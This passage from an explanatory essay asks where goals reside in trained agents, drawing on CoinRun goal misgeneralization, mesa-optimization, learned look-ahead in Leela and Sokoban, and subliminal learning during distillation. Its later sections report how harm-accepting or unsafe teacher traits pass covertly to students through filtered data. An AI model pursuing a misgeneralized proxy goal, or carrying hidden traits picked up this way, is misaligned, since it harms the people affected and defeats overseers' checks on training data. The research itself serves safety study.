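An agent with successor features stores its preferences as a list of weights that can be edited directly. In a program that searches, the objective can be an explicit rule, such as checkmate being worth 1. Editing that rule changes the program's choices where the search reaches the end of a game. Where the search stops earlier, stored values that still reflect the old rule can mislead the program.

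A network may also have learned to search without a separate search program. Researchers would then have to find and alter the internal activity that represents future moves.

| Where the goal may lie | What to alter | Expected result if it lies there |
|---|---|---|
| Action tendencies | Stored values and rewards, leaving the policy alone | The agent acts as before |
| Value estimates | The stored value of one state or action | Choices that involve that state or action change |
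| Preferences applied to a predictive map | The weight on one outcome | Choices change wherever that outcome matters, without new experience |
| Objective of an explicit search | The rule that scores outcomes | Choices change, more reliably when the search looks further ahead |
| Search learned inside a network | Internal activity that represents planned moves or their worth | The agent carries out the altered plan |

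An agent's goals can reside in more than one place. If AlphaZero's policy head, value head and rule for scoring finished games favor different moves, the move it plays depends on how long it searches.

### An actor and a critic with different proxies

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest measured case of one agent with two apparent goals. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so going to the coin, going to the wall and going right all earned the same reward.

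The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the objective it was trained on.

The agent learned by proximal policy optimization, an actor-critic method. To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

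To test the actor, the researchers made the end wall permeable. If the actor's choices had matched the critic's values, the agent would have stopped at the wall or returned to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall and fell as the agent kept going.

The actor's behavior therefore fits the goal of moving right, and the critic's values fit the goal of being at the wall, although the agent was rewarded for neither. Langosco and colleagues conclude that actors and critics have different inductive biases, meaning that they tend to generalize differently from the same data. One plausible reason is that the actor could do well by choosing almost the same action everywhere, while the critic needed a landmark to predict how close the reward was.

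The evidence about the actor is very strong for this one game. The critic is harder to interpret. Its training never included the space beyond the wall, so its low estimates there may reflect unfamiliar images rather than a preference for walls. It also predicts reward, and a prediction of reward at the wall becomes a goal only if something uses it to choose actions.

With more training, the critic's error could change the actor's behavior. If the critic values the wall at 9 and the space beyond at 5, and the discount factor is 0.99, the reward prediction error for running through is $0.99\times5-9$, or about −4. Training would then discourage the actor from leaving the wall, even though the wall has nothing to do with the reward.

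Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent pursue it far more often. Even with the right reward function, the agent needed training levels that separated the coin from its proxies.

### What the result suggests about distilled search

The CoinRun agent learned without search, so we can't infer from it what a distilled search would do. In AlphaZero, the policy head learns to copy visit counts that the value head influences. This should make the two heads agree more in positions that training covers, but it does little for positions that training never reaches, where they can contradict each other.

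Suppose an AlphaZero-style program used CoinRun's actor as its policy head and CoinRun's critic as its value head, and was standing at the permeable wall with no coin within reach. Suppose also that the policy head gave running through the wall a probability of 0.9 and staying a probability of 0.1, and that the values were 0.6 for running through and 0.9 for staying. With an exploration constant of 1 and untried moves worth 0, the search would first try staying after 53 visits to the other move. A search of 50 simulations would therefore never try staying, and the program would run through the wall. By 800 simulations, staying would have about 90% of the visits.

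The same stored network would follow the actor's proxy after a short search and the critic's proxy after a long one. If the program then trained on the longer search, the policy head would learn to stay at the wall. If a coin were close enough for the simulations to reach, the rules of the game could supply the true reward and override both proxies. These predictions are inferred from the selection rule, and no experiment with CoinRun has tested them.

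### Disagreements about what counts as the goal

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues named one possible source of such failures mesa-optimization, in which training produces a network that itself runs an optimization process. This process has an inner objective, which can differ from the outer objective the designer specified. On this account, the agent's goal would be inside the learned search.

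Langosco and colleagues accept that mesa-optimization could cause goal misgeneralization but point out that a learned optimizer may have the right objective, and that an agent may pursue the wrong one without optimizing anything internally. Their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and the CoinRun actor may have learned only a tendency to move right while avoiding obstacles.

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to a different assumption. Turner argued that reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained agent need not represent or pursue reward at all. CoinRun fits this well, since the reward of 10 strengthened the computations that moved the character right, and those computations continued when moving right no longer earned anything.

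The argument applies most directly to agents that learn a policy by trial and error. MuZero's Atari version predicts rewards and searches for actions that lead to them, so predicted reward is, by design, part of what it pursues. A trial-and-error learner might also come to represent its own reward signal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of a policy that aims to maximize the number its human supervisor records. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann consider this one of several goals that training could reinforce, along with goals that happen to correlate with reward.

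Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, locates an agent's goals in its learned value function. In this picture, a planner proposes plans, the value function scores them, and the agent carries out the ones that score well. Reward corrects the value function afterwards. If the reward changed, the agent's goals would therefore stay the same until learning updated the value function.

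In CoinRun, a critic learned a proxy, which supports part of this view. The actor's failure to follow the critic is weak evidence against the view, because that agent does not use its critic to score plans when it acts. A better test would use an agent whose stored values help it choose actions, such as MuZero or a person who looks one step ahead and then relies on stored values.

Ngo and colleagues propose a definition broad enough to cover most of these cases. A policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects its behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to some favored set of outcomes. Their clear example is PlaNet, an agent with a learned model of how states change and a learned model of reward. PlaNet generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead and uses the reward model to estimate the total reward along the way.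 If the reward model robustly represents desirable outcomes, those outcomes count as PlaNet's goals.

PlaNet also shows that an agent's ability is separate from its aim. Better state predictions make it more competent, but if its reward model is consistently biased, they can also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong outcome.

A policy trained without such models has no component labeled "reward". Ngo and colleagues count it as having internally represented goals if parts of the network implicitly play the same role, and they consider it an open question to what extent existing policies do this. Their argument about future systems depends on a prediction that training will increasingly favor internal planning, because planning uses limited data efficiently.

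Langosco and colleagues instead define goals by behavior. They ask whether an agent's path $\tau$ is more likely to come from something that pursues a reward function $R$ or from a fixed policy $d$, which they call a device:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward function or device is beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new situation but $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading competently for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

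The two definitions can classify the same policy differently. A policy that stores the right move towards the old location for every square would pass the behavioral test, but it predicts no outcomes and so has no internally represented goal in the sense of Ngo and colleagues. The behavioral test is easier to apply in a small world, but locating the goal requires looking inside the network.

### Look-ahead inside a policy network

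Leela's policy network does more than store moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a 109-million-parameter version, which they ran without any external search. This version was a distilled search, because it had learned to reproduce the search results of an earlier model.

The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square, so they could replace one square's numbers with those from a slightly altered position and see how the output changed. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its numbers in one middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among unrelated squares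 averaged 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that passes information from this future square back to the square of the immediate move. A simple classifier they trained on the network's internal activations predicted the player's move after next with 92% accuracy. The same classifier reached only 15% on a network with random parameters, so most of the information must have come from training.

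These results show that the policy network represents future moves and uses them, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. They do not show how it compares possible futures, because Jenner and colleagues looked at a single line of play and did not test whether the network weighs several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers multiple lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though the extent varies greatly with the position.

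A network can learn to plan without copying a search. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error, without a model of the game. Simple classifiers could predict from the agent's internal state the direction from which it would step onto each square and the direction in which it would push each box. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, as one would expect if it was using the time to plan.

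The researchers then edited the agent's plans in levels they had built with a short and a long route. They altered its internal state to mark the short route as one the agent would never take, and added a signal pointing towards the long route. In levels where the agent had to walk to the boxes, it took the long route and solved the level 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% for edits with random vectors. In levels where it had to push a box the long way, the edits worked 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random ones.

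This is strong evidence that the internal plan helps determine the route. It is weaker evidence about the goal, because the edited agent still put boxes on targets, only less efficiently. An intervention on the goal would have to change which squares the agent treats as targets, or how much it favors filling them. Bush and colleagues found that the agent builds routes backwards from the targets as well as forwards from the boxes, so its representation of the targets is a natural place to intervene.

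### When caution overrides the look-ahead

When a network looks ahead, its output does not always reflect the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, a middle or late layer selected the winning move, but the final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 such cases, compared with 23,601 similar puzzles that the network solved.

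The look-ahead in these puzzles worked much as Jenner and colleagues had described, but the style of play changed. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the cases, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. The late layers increasingly favored moves that kept the player's own king safe and reduced the opponent's threats.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether this caution caused the errors by shifting the network's internal activity so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The steering used formulas from an old version of Stockfish as a stand-in for safety, and the researchers ran causal tests on only one network, so they cannot say exactly how the network implements its caution.

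The value head disagreed with the policy head in 97% of these cases, giving a higher estimate to the position after the correct move. The researchers also ran the kind of search that produces Leela's training targets, and it put an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move. The caution therefore did not come from the objective or from what the search would have recommended in these positions. The policy network was probably cautious because quiet moves were usually right in training, and it carried the habit over to rare positions where they were wrong.

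Leela's preference for safety is a tendency that imperfect copying left in the policy, not a second objective, because both heads were trained on the same definition of winning. An observer who saw only the moves might conclude that Leela valued safety as well as winning. With enough search, the full engine still finds the winning moves, although the final layer's preferences slow it down.

### What a student inherits from a teacher's outputs

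Distillation can also transfer preferences that the training examples do not appear to contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in language models in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter instructs a teacher model to love cats, asks it to continue lists of random numbers, and discards any answer that contains anything but numbers. A student model trained on the remaining answers sometimes names the cat when asked for its favorite animal.

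Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical condition for subliminal learning. According to *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), if teacher and student start from the same parameters, a small training step on any output of the teacher either moves the student towards the teacher or is neutral, so the student can pick up traits unrelated to the examples. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer between different models.

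Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They trained their students with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's parameters instead of the parameters themselves. The effect was strongest when this addition had an intermediate size, and it vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the student's instructions. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the standard opening instructions from training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. Such a preference resembles a response tied to a context more than a goal that the model applies everywhere.

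Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two copies of one model to make opposite choices when a business objective conflicted with a risk of harm to people. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and different models were trained as students on only the correct answers. This training material contained no harmful requests or refusals.

Before this distillation, the harm-accepting teacher avoided the harmful option in 25% of test scenarios and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56%. One student avoided it in 31% of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 59% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. Another student showed almost as large a gap. A second family of teachers had weaker effects, and one of its students showed almost none. The teachers' dispositions also had no consistent effect on whether students complied with harmful requests,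 so the students had not become safer or less safe in general.

Part of the signal lay in the roughly 2% of answer positions where the other teacher would have chosen a different next word or word fragment. When Tang and Yen left those positions out of training, the gap between the students fell from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points in one case and from 23.5 to 9.5 in the other. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not reduce the gap. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), masking the first such position in each example also weakened the transfer, but the trait still grew stronger with more training data, so part of the signal must lie elsewhere.

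A student can acquire a teacher's behavior without training on the teacher's text. In a further test, Tang and Yen let students write their own answers and used the teacher only to score the words. Students scored by the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 7 to 9 points less often than those scored by the harm-avoiding one. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found a similar effect with a misaligned teacher. Students trained to match that teacher's probabilities on text from a well-behaved model acquired the teacher's behavior at about the usual rate.

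AlphaZero's policy head also learns from a teacher's probabilities, in this case the share of search visits each move receives, so it too could acquire tendencies that no one intended to teach. This is an analogy, though, because none of these language-model studies distilled a search, and their teachers' traits came from instructions or special training.

The studies also do not show where in the student the preference ends up. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), the teacher's filtered records contained less consequential actions than those of an unbiased model, so a student that merely copied the visible actions should have become more cautious. The student instead acquired the teacher's unsafe tendency. This rules out simple copying of the visible actions, but the tendency could still lie in the student's action probabilities or in some representation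 that favors certain outcomes.

### Habits of choosing a goal

People may select goals by habit and then plan how to reach them, as Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris proposed in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015). This spares them from comparing every possible outcome, while still letting them plan around obstacles. Someone who always has lunch at the same café, for example, can find a new route when the street is closed, but may keep going there after the food gets worse.

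In the six-state world, such a person would select state 5 out of habit and then plan a route to it. After transition revaluation, the plan would correctly lead through state 2. After reward revaluation, the person would wrongly start in state 1, because they would still head for state 5, which now gives a reward of 1. Policy revaluation would also cause an error, because state 7 had never been worth selecting as a goal.

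| Change | Predictive map | Habitual goal with a planned route |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards change | Correct start | Wrong start |
| Routes change | Wrong start | Correct start |
| A later choice should change | Wrong start | Wrong start |

The participants in Momennejad and colleagues' experiments adapted better to new rewards than to new routes, so habitual goal selection cannot be the main explanation of their choices. But they had practiced only briefly, and a habit of choosing a particular goal might take much longer to form. An experimenter could test for such a habit by training people for many sessions, then changing the rewards for some and the routes for others. If people adapted better to new routes, the habit would lie in the choice of goal rather than in the actions that lead to it.
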